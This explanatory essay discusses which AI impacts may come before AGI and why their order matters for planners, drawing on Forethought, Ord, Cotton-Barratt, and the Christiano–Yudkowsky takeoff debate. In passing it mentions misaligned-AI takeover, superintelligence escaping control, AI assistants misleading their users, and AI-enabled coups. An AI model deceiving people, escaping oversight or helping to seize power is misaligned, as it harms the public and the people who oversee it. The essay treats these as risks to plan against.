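# Which AI impacts will come before AGI, and why their order matters for preparation

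## What early AI impacts are and how the question arose

Early AI impacts are changes that artificial intelligence causes before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and that are large enough to alter the course of later changes. AGI means AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. People often reason about its arrival as if it will appear in a world much like the present one, with roughly the same governments, companies, weapons and public opinion. In *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, Kokotajlo (2020) called this the default way of reasoning about AGI, but added that almost everyone expects the world to be importantly different by then.

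Strategists sometimes deliberately assume that the world will stay the same until AGI arrives, because it is hard to say anything definite about a technology of unknown date otherwise. This assumption becomes a mistake if AI changes the world first. The institutions, technologies, distribution of power and public beliefs that exist when AGI arrives make up its background world, and most plans depend on that world more than planners acknowledge. For instance, a plan for a government agency to inspect the first AGI assumes that the agency will still have authority over AI companies and that its inspectors will still be able to tell genuine documents from forged ones.

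### What counts as "before AGI"

The definition of AGI given above is close to the one that RAND (2025), an American research organisation, adopted in a report with the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The word "cognitive" excludes bricklaying and other physical labour, so AGI in this sense could arrive well before capable robots. The definition also requires "most" tasks without specifying which tasks count or how large a share is enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, points out this gap in a similar definition.

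Sarma and colleagues list several rival definitions of AGI. Under one, AI must match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Under another, it only has to be able to automate nearly all of AI research. A third scores AI as a percentage, using the test batteries that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%. In planning exercises in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

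Narrow AI, the opposite of general AI, handles one kind of task. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) explains that a narrow system can be superhuman, as a pocket calculator is, and that a general one can be clumsy, as the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google concludes from this that AGI arrived with language models, a
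 position he also took in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig of Stanford. Joscha Bach, who helped to found AGI research, disagrees, arguing that a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn.

Whether an AI impact counts as coming before AGI can depend on how AGI is defined. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said that an unreleased model generated the proposed proof and that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then helped to formalise and check it. The proof had not yet been independently scrutinised when the company announced it. By Agüera y Arcas's definition, this happened years after AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI at about the time of Astra's release that "I do think we're there", which would put the proof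 in AGI's first days. By the economic definition it happened before AGI, since the public evidence does not show that Astra is superior at most economically valuable work, as Bauschard (2026) argued in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* the day after the release. Measurement cannot settle the disagreement. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), no generally accepted test for AGI exists, and neither Brockman nor Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, who declared that "AGI has arrived", named a definition or a threshold. The economic definition at least refers to something that observers can check in workplaces, and by that definition AGI has not yet arrived.

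Unlike AGI, which is defined by what a system can do, transformative AI is defined by its effect on society, which must be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Narrow systems for designing drugs and materials might transform society without AGI, and an AGI that its makers kept isolated would not transform society at first. Some researchers set a numerical threshold, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Others use the term far more loosely. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* found usages that require only the reorganisation of an industry, a standard by which the transformation began some time ago.

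An intelligence explosion is very fast progress that results when AI takes over the work of improving AI. It affects the order of events because it would leave less time for anything else to come first.

### Three dates for one technology

The question "When will AI do this?" has at least three answers. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates for a capability: when it first exists, when people have built it into widely used products or ways of working, and when it measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or the balance between states. The first date may pass unnoticed, because a new capability probably appears inside the company that developed it, and laboratory tests, which measure narrow performance well, may not show whether a system has the broad abilities that matter most.

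Usable electric dynamos and motors existed by the 1880s, and some American factory owners installed them before 1900, but productivity across manufacturing did not rise until two to four decades later. The usual explanation is that owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor that drove the same belts and shafts. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

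Diffusion, the spread of a technology from first availability to wide and effective use, can now happen much faster. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, had 100 million users within two months. It reached a billion weekly users in less than four years, while Facebook took eight and a half, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. The date of effective use is harder to fix. OpenAI put the number of search-like questions that people ask ChatGPT at about a fifth of Google's volume in November 2026, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). That is the company's own count, and a change in how people look things up matters less than a change in national productivity, but it is a measurable change in a habit that hundreds of millions of people share.

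Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will be adopted as slowly as electricity was, because software reaches its users through the cloud almost at once and a capable enough system might help with its own adoption. The Astral Codex Ten essay *My AI Opinions* illustrates the second point, arguing that a firm that adopted computers had to find an IT department, security experts and specialist software, while a firm that adopts AGI can leave all that to the AGI.

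The three dates also explain some apparent disagreements. Computer scientists usually forecast the first date and economists the third, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour before 2045 may both be right. Most forecasters date AGI from when the capability exists, whereas an early impact has to be felt. For an impact to come before AGI, a weaker system must therefore get through all three stages before a stronger one gets through the first. This is hard for any change that needs millions of people to alter how they work. It is easier for changes in security, because one small group can do serious damage with a tool for breaking into computers, even if hardly anyone else uses it.

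### From a brainstorm to a research question

Kokotajlo's 2020 article began as a project of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and was published as a blog post because Kokotajlo considered it a speculative brainstorm. The article describes two ways to reason without knowing what the world will be like. One is to reason so abstractly that the conclusions hold whatever happens, and the other is to list particular changes and check the reasoning against each. Kokotajlo tried the second, collecting entries from conversations, searches and existing lists, including Wikipedia's list of emerging technologies and the projects of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Kokotajlo then marked which entries might affect when AGI arrives, how technically difficult it is to make safe, the politics around it, or how chaotic the world would be.

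With Asya Bergal, Kokotajlo also made a button that produced random futures. The user gave each possibility a probability of happening before advanced AGI, and the program drew a world from those numbers. The worlds looked so wild that Kokotajlo once decided that the probabilities must be too high. The program treated every possibility as independent of the others, and it ordinarily showed only which ones had happened by the time AGI came, not their order. To get an order, the user could follow a slower procedure of drawing five years of events, revising the probabilities in light of them, and drawing again.

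The order of AI impacts became a subject in its own right on 18 December 2025, when Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Sourbut published *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the transition to advanced AI. They argued that forecasters had given a great deal of explicit attention to the date of AGI and very little to the sequence of changes before it. They thought many planners had inherited a picture that contains only the fastest and most decisive changes, while others had reacted by dismissing rapid change altogether. A few months later, Sarma and colleagues took a similar position in their work on government planning, asking how to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of when AGI will arrive. Their report is itself a small example of what it discusses, since language models drafted most of the prose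 and the researchers directed, corrected and checked it.

### What might come first

Forethought sorts possible early impacts into five groups. The economic group includes faster growth, advanced robots in factories and homes, and shifts in which resources, such as energy, are scarce. The scientific group ranges from quicker medical research to the automation of AI research, the one entry that could set off an intelligence explosion. The epistemic group concerns how people come to know things and make decisions together. For example, strategic foresight might become as routine as weather forecasting, or misinformation might be tailored to each reader on a mass scale. The power and influence group includes mass unemployment, much more centralised control of armed forces, and wide access to knowledge of biological weapons. The last group, for which Forethought uses "existential" only as an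 approximate label, includes AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, emulations of human brains, and takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend.

The grouping is loose. Mass unemployment would fit as well under economics as under power, and some entries cover both a change and its opposite, such as a glut or a shortage of energy. Takeover by misaligned AI is hard to picture from systems far below AGI, so the other changes seem likely to come before it. The word "first" is also difficult to apply. The newsletter edition, Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, acknowledges that these changes will mostly not be discrete events. They will build up side by side at different speeds, and any order among them is the order in which they cross certain thresholds. That order therefore depends partly on which thresholds are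 chosen. An economic impact comes very early if a change in one firm's payroll is enough to count, but it may come near the end if it has to show up in national growth figures.

Most of the effects now come from general-purpose models instead of separate tools. In 2020 Kokotajlo listed mostly separate tools, including theorem provers, forecasting tools, persuasion tools and language tools. That was reasonable at a time when a program that played Go did nothing else. One entry, a "weak AGI" that could learn every human task but perform it worse than a skilled person, was closer to what followed. Testers have since tried a single model, Astra, on reasoning, web browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. Separate tools would have had their impacts in roughly the order they were invented. When one model brings a dozen abilities at once, the order depends more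 on who adopts it, what the law allows and how much error each use can tolerate. The order of technical progress still matters, because a model can be exceptional in one domain and poor in another.

In December 2026 the best models surpass most people at many well-specified intellectual tasks but remain less dependable at long stretches of practical work. Astra, released on 3 September, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate ordinary computer programs, according to figures collected by AGI Society. On ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of whom pay, according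 to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Microsoft (2026) estimated that 17.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used generative AI in the first quarter of the year, but use varied widely between countries. Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026) reports rates from the same research of 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States. Developed countries averaged 27.5% and developing ones 15.4%, and The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reported that this gap had grown by 1.5 percentage points since the second half of 2025.

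## Why the order of impacts may matter as much as the date of AGI

Forethought argues that the quick and uneven spread of AI should change how people prepare for AGI. Its argument rests on several premises, some stronger than others.

Several AI impacts could plausibly be the first large change. Whichever comes first will alter the conditions in which people meet the next one, because it will affect who has power, what tools exist and what people believe about AI. The best preparation for AGI depends on those conditions, so a planner who knew the likely order would prepare differently. Forethought adds that people today have more influence over early changes than over late ones, which makes the early ones worth working on in their own right. Understanding early changes would therefore guide action at least as much as understanding AI timelines, the forecasts of when AGI will exist.

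The order of AI impacts matters for preparation only if the best plan depends on what happens first. Planners who think that everything depends on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims its makers intend, come close to believing that one plan is best in every case. Lizka Vaintrob, one of the article's three authors, disagreed in an accompanying post, warning that most current preparation could end up almost worthless, or at least far less effective, if earlier AI transforms the world before AGI arrives. The loss must depend on the kind of preparation. A method for detecting deception in an AI model would keep most of its value under any government, but years spent winning the trust of one ministry would be of little use if that ministry lost its influence.

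### Three paths to AGI

Forethought illustrates the claim about preparation with three hypothetical paths. In one, a silent intelligence explosion, AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid improvement. People then suddenly face superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which may be outside anyone's control. AGI arrives in a world much like today's, with the main decision-making institutions still in place. Planners who expected this path would concentrate on preparing to automate safety research, presumably because people would have too little time to do it themselves. They might also lay the groundwork for a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the critical period. They could leave most other problems to a world that has superintelligence to help with them.

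In a turbocharged economy, AI systems take on increasingly ambitious tasks, and growth speeds up across many sectors well before any intelligence explosion. People learn by trial and error to handle autonomous AI agents of roughly human ability. Research accelerates but still needs humans. There are more billionaires and trillionaires, and many workers lose their jobs. By the time anyone can build AGI, AI is a much bigger political issue than today, governments may struggle to keep up with industry, and quite different groups may be in power. Plans that need strong political will and look hopeless now might become feasible, but those that need a competent government might not. Forethought therefore recommends contingency plans in case governments fall behind private groups or stop acting in their citizens' interest. It also recommends building legal and technical frameworks for AI agents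 early. Society could end up richer, more experienced with AI and readier to pay for safety, but it could also have a growing unemployed class and small elites making the key decisions out of public view.

Forethought calls the remaining path "epistemics first". Here AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, working in the background as infrastructure rather than as a tool people pick up for a particular job. People who use the right systems understand their situation much better than anyone can today, and large groups may become able to reach deliberate agreement. Planners who expected this would start preparing ambitious coordination schemes and put less effort into plans that depend on how institutions make decisions now. They would also study how the change could go wrong, for instance if many people's AI assistants actively misled them, and look for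 ways to measure how trustworthy different tools are.

The three paths support the claim about preparation, but less clearly than they first seem to. Much of the preparation for the silent path and the turbocharged economy would be the same. The main task on the silent path is automating safety research, which is one way to put a huge amount of automated intellectual labour to good use, as Forethought recommends for the turbocharged economy. The paths conflict more over how far to rely on existing institutions and which problems to postpone. Leaving propaganda and unemployment for superintelligence to sort out makes sense on the silent path, but it would be reckless on the other two, where those problems come years before superintelligence.

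Other scenarios besides these three are possible. A reader of the newsletter proposed one in which AI agents negotiate, contract and trade on people's behalf. If handled well, this shift could allow agreements that are too costly to reach today, but if handled badly, it could move most economic activity into dealings between agents that humans neither oversee nor benefit from. The scenario would combine features of the turbocharged economy and epistemics first, so a plan made for only one of them would miss part of it.

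### Why early changes may be easier to influence

The claim that people today have more influence over early changes comes from an older question about when an hour of work does the most good. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord started from the fact that people see the distant future less clearly than the near future. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later find that the danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. So, other things being equal, work on a distant threat is worth more the later it is done.

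Other things are not equal, and Ord describes four reasons to start sooner:

- **Course setting:** a correction pays more the earlier it comes, because less effort then goes in the wrong direction.
- **Self-improvement:** a skill or an efficient organisation is useful for longer if someone acquires it early.
- **Growth:** an hour spent recruiting people to a cause could produce a hundred hours of later work.
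- **Serial depth:** some projects consist of stages that nobody can carry out at the same time, as builders cannot put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth.

Ord was least sure about serial depth. Together, these considerations favour building general resources and changing direction now, and leaving detailed research on particular threats until later. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too soon has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that early work on growth or direction has ten times the value it would have later. These are guesses about orders of magnitude, but if they are roughly right, timing can matter more than most differences in skill.

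Research into the order of AI impacts is itself course setting, so by this reasoning it should come early. The same reasoning favors direct work on early impacts, which are close enough to foresee, and counts against detailed work on late ones. The case against such detailed work has weakened since 2014, because the expected date of AGI has barely moved and is now twelve years closer. In 2014, Ord cited a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and he treated most of the danger as 25 to 35 years away. His own median is now 2038, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of an interview (Wiblin, 2026). The two dates are not quite comparable, because the 2038 figure is for AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of science.

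Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), also argued for working directly on risks that might come soon. Only people working now can deal with early risks, while many others will have the chance to work on later ones. Each person's work is therefore a larger share of the total effort on early risks, and it has more effect per hour where extra work brings diminishing returns.

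Cotton-Barratt compared safety work for AI that arrives soon, within two decades, with safety work for AI that arrives later, in the five decades after that. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work on it adds roughly the same chance of solving it. It follows that the value of one extra hour is inversely proportional to the total. The ratio of the value of "soon" work to "later" work is then a product of three factors:

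(probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon ÷ relevance to later) × (total work on later ÷ total work on soon)

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and that the later case would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these medians gives about 3.3, so by these estimates an extra hour aimed at the early case was worth about three times as much as one aimed at the later case.

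A second model reverses the result. It assumes that work attracts more work and that both fields grow exponentially, so the same amount of added work has a larger proportional effect on the field with less past work. The researchers' median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work. The ratio therefore becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He concluded only that neither kind of work is better by several orders of magnitude, with a weak suggestion that early scenarios deserved more attention. The estimates may not support even that conclusion, because the product in the first model ranges from about 0.12, using the lowest figure anyone gave for each factor, to about 150, using the highest.

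Forethought applies this reasoning to a series of different events instead of two possible dates for one event. Probability then no longer counts against early work, since many early changes are at least as likely as the late ones. But Cotton-Barratt could ignore importance because the same catastrophe was at stake in both cases, while a planner comparing faster office work with the arrival of superintelligence has to include it. If an early and a late change are equally likely and equally important, and the other medians hold, an hour of work on the early one is worth fifteen times an hour on the late one. A late change more than fifteen times as important would still deserve priority. Forethought accepts the general point, noting that small transformations tend to come before big ones and that some late problems need an early start. Among early changes, the strongest candidates for priority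 are those that help decide who controls the later ones, since they take on part of the later ones' importance.

Forethought also argues that early changes are easier to predict than later ones. This is probably true, but early changes are still hard to predict. Forethought itself notes that lockdowns went from unthinkable to normal in many Western countries within a few months in 2020. It also quotes an optimistic case for hypertext publishing from 1991, about six years before the web was commonplace. Even that author thought it would be hard to reach as many readers as serious books do.

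### Which problems can wait for better AI

A simple argument for ignoring almost everything except alignment is that a misaligned superintelligence will take over whatever else we prepare for, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems better than people can. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), accept this argument for some problems. For example, if AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching for drug candidates by hand has limited value because AI will quickly find many more. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably come late, though they would like a few people to develop expertise in it.

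Their test for the rest is that a problem cannot wait if it arises before AI that could solve it, or if the opportunity to deal with it closes before such AI exists. The first condition depends on the order in which AI capabilities arrive. For example, AI that can distort public reasoning may well come before AI that can competently govern such systems. Similarly, a person or group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or an AI company before more capable AI exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than takeover by AI itself, because it is surely easier for AI to help people who already have power than to start without any. More capable AI developed later could not be relied on to restore the balance, since those who had seized power would control it.

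Precedent is one of several reasons opportunities can close early. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant space agreement has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, so the next one may still be in force during an intelligence explosion.

The order may also matter because institutions and people adapt slowly. Treaties take years to negotiate, politicians serve fixed terms, and people need time to learn. More intelligence does not shorten these processes by much. To illustrate what happens when events move faster than these processes, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would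 have been quite different and much riskier.

Order also matters because some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, and so agree in advance to share. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to sign. The logic is sound, but the agreement works only if the winner keeps its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible is very challenging.

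They also point out that work done now can change when advanced AI becomes useful and to whom. In early 2025, British and American civil servants in sensitive posts could not easily use the best publicly available models. In a crisis, a government in that position might not have permission to use existing AI that could help.

The abilities needed to solve a problem may also arrive at different times. Ord makes this point in Wiblin's interview, comparing a superintelligent system in a data centre to an exceptionally bright university graduate who still lacks practical experience, relationships and other people's trust. Ord estimates that such a system would need between six months and 20 years before it could do senior jobs, depending on the job. If Ord is right, it is safer to leave a question in mathematics to superintelligence than to leave it the reform of a police force.

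A chance that AI will solve a problem in time reduces the expected value of working on it now, but doesn't eliminate it. If there is a 75% chance that AI will make today's work on a problem redundant, that work keeps about a quarter of its value. It would still be worth doing if the problem were ten times as important as the alternatives.

### What knowing the order is worth

Information is valuable to a planner when it can improve a decision. The example below illustrates this with invented payoffs. Plan A might be to train the staff of an existing agency, and plan B to build arrangements that do not depend on any one agency. Plan C might be to run a set of quick technical projects, and plan D to found a new research field.

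| Plan | Payoff in one case | Payoff in the other | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 if the world is unchanged | 2 if it has changed | 6 |
| B | 4 if the world is unchanged | 8 if it has changed | 6 |
| C | 10 if AGI is early | 6 if it is late | 8 |
| D | 3 if AGI is early | 8 if it is late | 5.5 |

A planner who does not know whether AI will have changed the world before AGI can expect 6 from either A or B. A planner who knows will choose A if the world is unchanged and B if it has changed, for an average of (10 + 8) ÷ 2, or 9, so knowing the order is worth 3. A planner who does not know the date of AGI will choose C and can expect 8. One who knows the date will choose C if AGI is early and D if it is late, which also averages 9. Knowing the date is worth only 1 because C does fairly well even when AGI comes late.

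With different payoffs, knowing the date can be worth more than knowing the order. Suppose that plan C spends its whole budget in three years and yields 10 if AGI is early but nothing if it is late, while plan D yields 2 if AGI is early and 10 if it is late. Without knowing the date, the best choice is D, which yields 6 on average. Knowing the date lets us choose the better plan in either case and get 10, so that knowledge is worth 4.

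So whether order or date matters more depends on how badly a plan fails when it gets each one wrong. Forethought describes plans that would do poorly in the wrong kind of world, but does not compare them with plans that would do poorly at the wrong date. "At least as action-guiding" is a reasonable judgement about the plans people currently make, but it could easily be false for a particular organisation. The date is probably more useful to a charity deciding how fast to spend its endowment, while a group that advises governments on AI law would probably benefit more from knowing the order.

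Nobody will know the order or the date perfectly. With the payoffs in the table, a forecast of the order that is right 70% of the time raises the expected result from 6 to 7.2. An equally reliable forecast of the date does not raise it, because C remains the better plan until the planner is about 78% sure that AGI will be late. For someone already 90% sure that the world will be unchanged, even perfect knowledge of the order raises the expected result by only 0.6, so people who see little point in studying early impacts may just be confident that there will not be any.

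Evidence about the date of AGI is also evidence about the world it will arrive in. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord observes that if transformative AI arrives in 2028, the American president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be the same as now. By 2035, there may be different leading companies, double-digit unemployment and strong public feeling about AI. The evidence is incomplete because a silent intelligence explosion could also come in 2035 after years of modest effects, and because some of the changes Ord imagines, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, need not result from AI.

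A better argument for studying the order may be that the date is so hard to predict. Ord gives an 80% range of three to 100 years for transformative AI, and doubts that the uncertainty will resolve before it arrives. Researchers have studied the order far less, so the next year of research will probably reveal more about it than about the date. Forethought suggests asking, for each possible change, what capabilities it needs, who is investing in it or resisting it, how long adoption would take, whether it implies that some other technology already exists, and whether anyone could deliberately speed it up. People can investigate these questions, though the answers may turn out to be as uncertain as AI timelines.

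### Preparing for the silent path anyway

Some strategists would still put most of their effort into the silent path. Some believe AGI will come too fast for anything else to happen first. *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* (Dickens, 2026), for instance, argues that there is no plausible middle ground between a slowdown in AI progress and a world that superintelligence has made radically strange. But even someone who thinks the silent path fairly unlikely could favour preparing for it, because it is so dangerous and few others would be paying attention. It is also easier to plan for, because the world before AGI would be much like today's.

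Forethought replies that the other paths also offer extra leverage, and that in practice people often seem poorly placed to help in a silent explosion. It acknowledges that the second point is a subjective judgement, based on an impression that the measures people propose for that scenario are underwhelming, and it does not review those measures. Forethought also suspects that the silent path gets too much attention because it is easier to picture than a world that has already changed a great deal. This does not settle the objection, because the path could be popular among specialists and still be neglected by everyone else.

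Cotton-Barratt's reasoning gives the objection some support. As with an early change, nobody will have a later chance to prepare for a silent explosion. If the stakes are the same, the next hour of effort is worth twice as much on a scenario that has a fifth of the probability but gets a tenth of the total work. That advantage shrinks as more people take up the work, so it justifies a generous share of the effort but not all of it. Forethought calls a focus on the silent path less robust than its supporters suppose, though not clearly wrong. If the path is as dangerous as they say, they also have a reason to make it less likely by bringing other uses of AI forward.

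Ord takes a similar view of early AGI, a scenario that overlaps with the silent path but is not identical to it. Ord wants governments and universities to hedge more against early arrival, but suspects that specialists may already be betting on it rather than hedging. In the interview that Wiblin summarises, Ord grants that work for short timelines is more neglected and more concrete. Even so, a five-year project that loses 20% or even 50% of its expected value because AI might arrive first can still be the better choice if it would otherwise achieve ten times as much. Ord's solution is for people to specialise in different scenarios, so that somebody covers each one. Applied to the order of impacts, that would mean some people keep working on the silent path while others prepare for a world that AI has already changed.

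The path Forethought finds most attractive raises a different worry. Better foresight tools would be very useful to whoever had them first, and a reader of Vaintrob's post noted that this would quite possibly be a government. An authoritarian government could use its superior strategic insight to make its power permanent without misleading any citizens, and the public might never learn that the technology existed. Vaintrob shared the concern and replied that who gets access to such tools matters as well as how they work.

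Others at Forethought had described much the same danger. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that senior officials or company leaders could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in strategic planning and persuasion, and build up enough power to stage a coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI strategists to work without rest, searching huge amounts of data for loopholes in the rules and material for blackmailing opponents. A temporary lead could also widen. Ord notes in the interview that a laboratory one year behind stays one year behind while progress is steady, but the first to accelerate sharply could end up many years' worth of progress ahead.

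The tools may be part of the remedy. Another reader replied to Vaintrob that it is often easier to check whether a proposal would concentrate power than to devise one that does not, which favours defenders as long as they can see what others are doing. Secrecy and misdirection work against defenders, who then have to guess what to check for. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing the most advanced systems among several parties, and having governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one independent supplier. These measures have to be in place before anyone has a decisive lead, so the case for working on them now is strongest if foresight tools are among the first large impacts to arrive.

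## Whether AI will change much before AGI

Studying early impacts makes sense only if there will be some. Researchers have mostly debated this as a question of takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from being useful to being far more capable than people. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems have years to change the world before the strongest ones exist, while in a fast one they have months at most.

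### The argument from weaker systems

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, gave the best-known argument for a slow takeoff in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful. Suppose a company could raise a certain sum to train an AI that can take over the world. Six months earlier, a rival could have raised half as much to train an AI that merely transforms the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. The strongest system could arrive in an unchanged world only if investors missed that opportunity. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated this argument in a long online chat.

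Christiano made this testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. When the two talked, output was growing at 3 to 4% a year, fast enough to double in roughly two decades. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. People living through that would know something extraordinary was happening, and Christiano thinks AGI will appear in a world like that.

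The test is awkward for anyone who expects AGI soon. If output first doubles within a single year in 2030, the four-year doubling has to happen between 2026 and 2029 at the latest. Growth in 2026 has been ordinary, so output would have to grow by about 25% in each of the following three years. People who don't believe that will happen must either expect explosive growth after 2030 or give up the test.

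Kokotajlo searched the historical record for exceptions, periods in which output doubled without having already doubled over a period four times as long. The 300 years after 1300 come close. But output had shrunk between 1100 and 1300, so some of that growth was probably recovery, and an earlier doubling rules the case out anyway.

A bigger problem is that world output is a blunt measure. If AI made half of what people buy ten times cheaper and didn't change the price of the rest, the same shopping basket would cost 45% less. If it made that half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket would cost about 50% less. Those two worlds would be very different, but their growth figures would differ little.

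Humans are the most troublesome counterexample to smooth progress. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, yet they have less than a tenth of our effect on the planet. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimps for the ability to do science or build things, so that ability could appear abruptly as a side effect of something else. AI developers work on usefulness directly, so he expects it to rise more smoothly.

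Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the debate. In the chat, he said a fast takeoff would be more likely if research spending jumped from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year, or if people refused for a long time to use AI in AI research and then suddenly changed their minds.

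### An ordinary economy until the end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s, expects economic growth to stay at its usual few percent a year until an AI kills everyone. He accepts that weaker systems will come first, but argues that a system with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the impact. He often illustrates this with a nuclear pile. The reaction dies away if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but grows without outside help if each leads to 1.001. A pile just short of that threshold existed an hour before the first working one, but it was useless as a power source. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that can improve itself may cross a similar threshold.

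The other half of his case concerns regulation and slow adoption. He points out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day but getting permission to sell it takes years, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. Houses, aircraft and medical devices face similar obstacles. In his example, the company that ends the world could have used the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but everyone would have died a few years before regulators approved it.

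Christiano thought it improbable that every country would block everything. Factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and the contents of data centres can all be improved, and he expected some government to allow it. He also asked why, if a prototype can go from useless to world-ending, nobody sees a product go from nothing to $100 billion a year. Yudkowsky replied, in part, that bureaucracy stops such products and that major inventions often come from odd projects outside the main stream of investment, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which took a tiny share of the world's spending on transport.

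Regulation is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon double world output, but a much weaker reason to expect no early impacts, because many of them don't need anyone's permission. For example, criminals can use AI to break into banks, and AI companies can use their own models for research, without applying for a licence. When asked what the world might look like ten years on without AGI, Yudkowsky himself listed self-driving cars, far better coding assistants, and artificial companions that had become a hundred-billion-dollar industry and a source of moral panic. Some of those would count as early impacts in the sense used here, though he doesn't think they would save anyone.

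He also doubted that early impacts would make people behave as strategists hope. Christiano had written that everyone will probably be "freaking out" before incredibly powerful AI arrives. Yudkowsky compared this to Covid-19, when the world was alarmed but American drug regulators kept working slowly, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. This seems to me the most useful part of his case for planners, because it holds at any takeoff speed. If a plan relies on a frightening event to create political will, its backers also need a reason to think that will would go toward their plan.

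### Institutions that set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect institutions to slow AI down, but they don't expect a sudden jump at the end. They predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI would transform the economy and society over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor.

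Their stages run from new methods through products to adoption, much like the three dates that Sarma and colleagues distinguish. Each stage needs its own evidence. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan listed benchmarks for methods, trials with working professionals for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the final stage, in which organisations and laws adapt. A record benchmark score is therefore evidence about methods, but little evidence about the other stages.

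The delays have several causes. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, became superhuman in hours because it could play itself millions of times and losing did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took over two decades because practice on real roads had to be safe. Much of an organisation's knowledge exists only in its employees' heads, where models can't access it. New knowledge in medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies limit for good reasons.

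Narayanan and Kapoor also give little weight to figures that show AI spreading faster than earlier technologies. About 40% of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20% in three years. But computers were expensive, while chatbots are cheap or free, and the comparison leaves out how many hours people spend using either.

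Their argument is meant to hold even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because they think benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. That assumption is strongest for hospitals and courts, and weaker inside an AI company, where the developer is also the adopter and can change how it works in a week. On that point they offered a forecast more than an argument, which was that automation would continue to take a gradually larger part in AI development, with no single moment at which AI began to improve itself.

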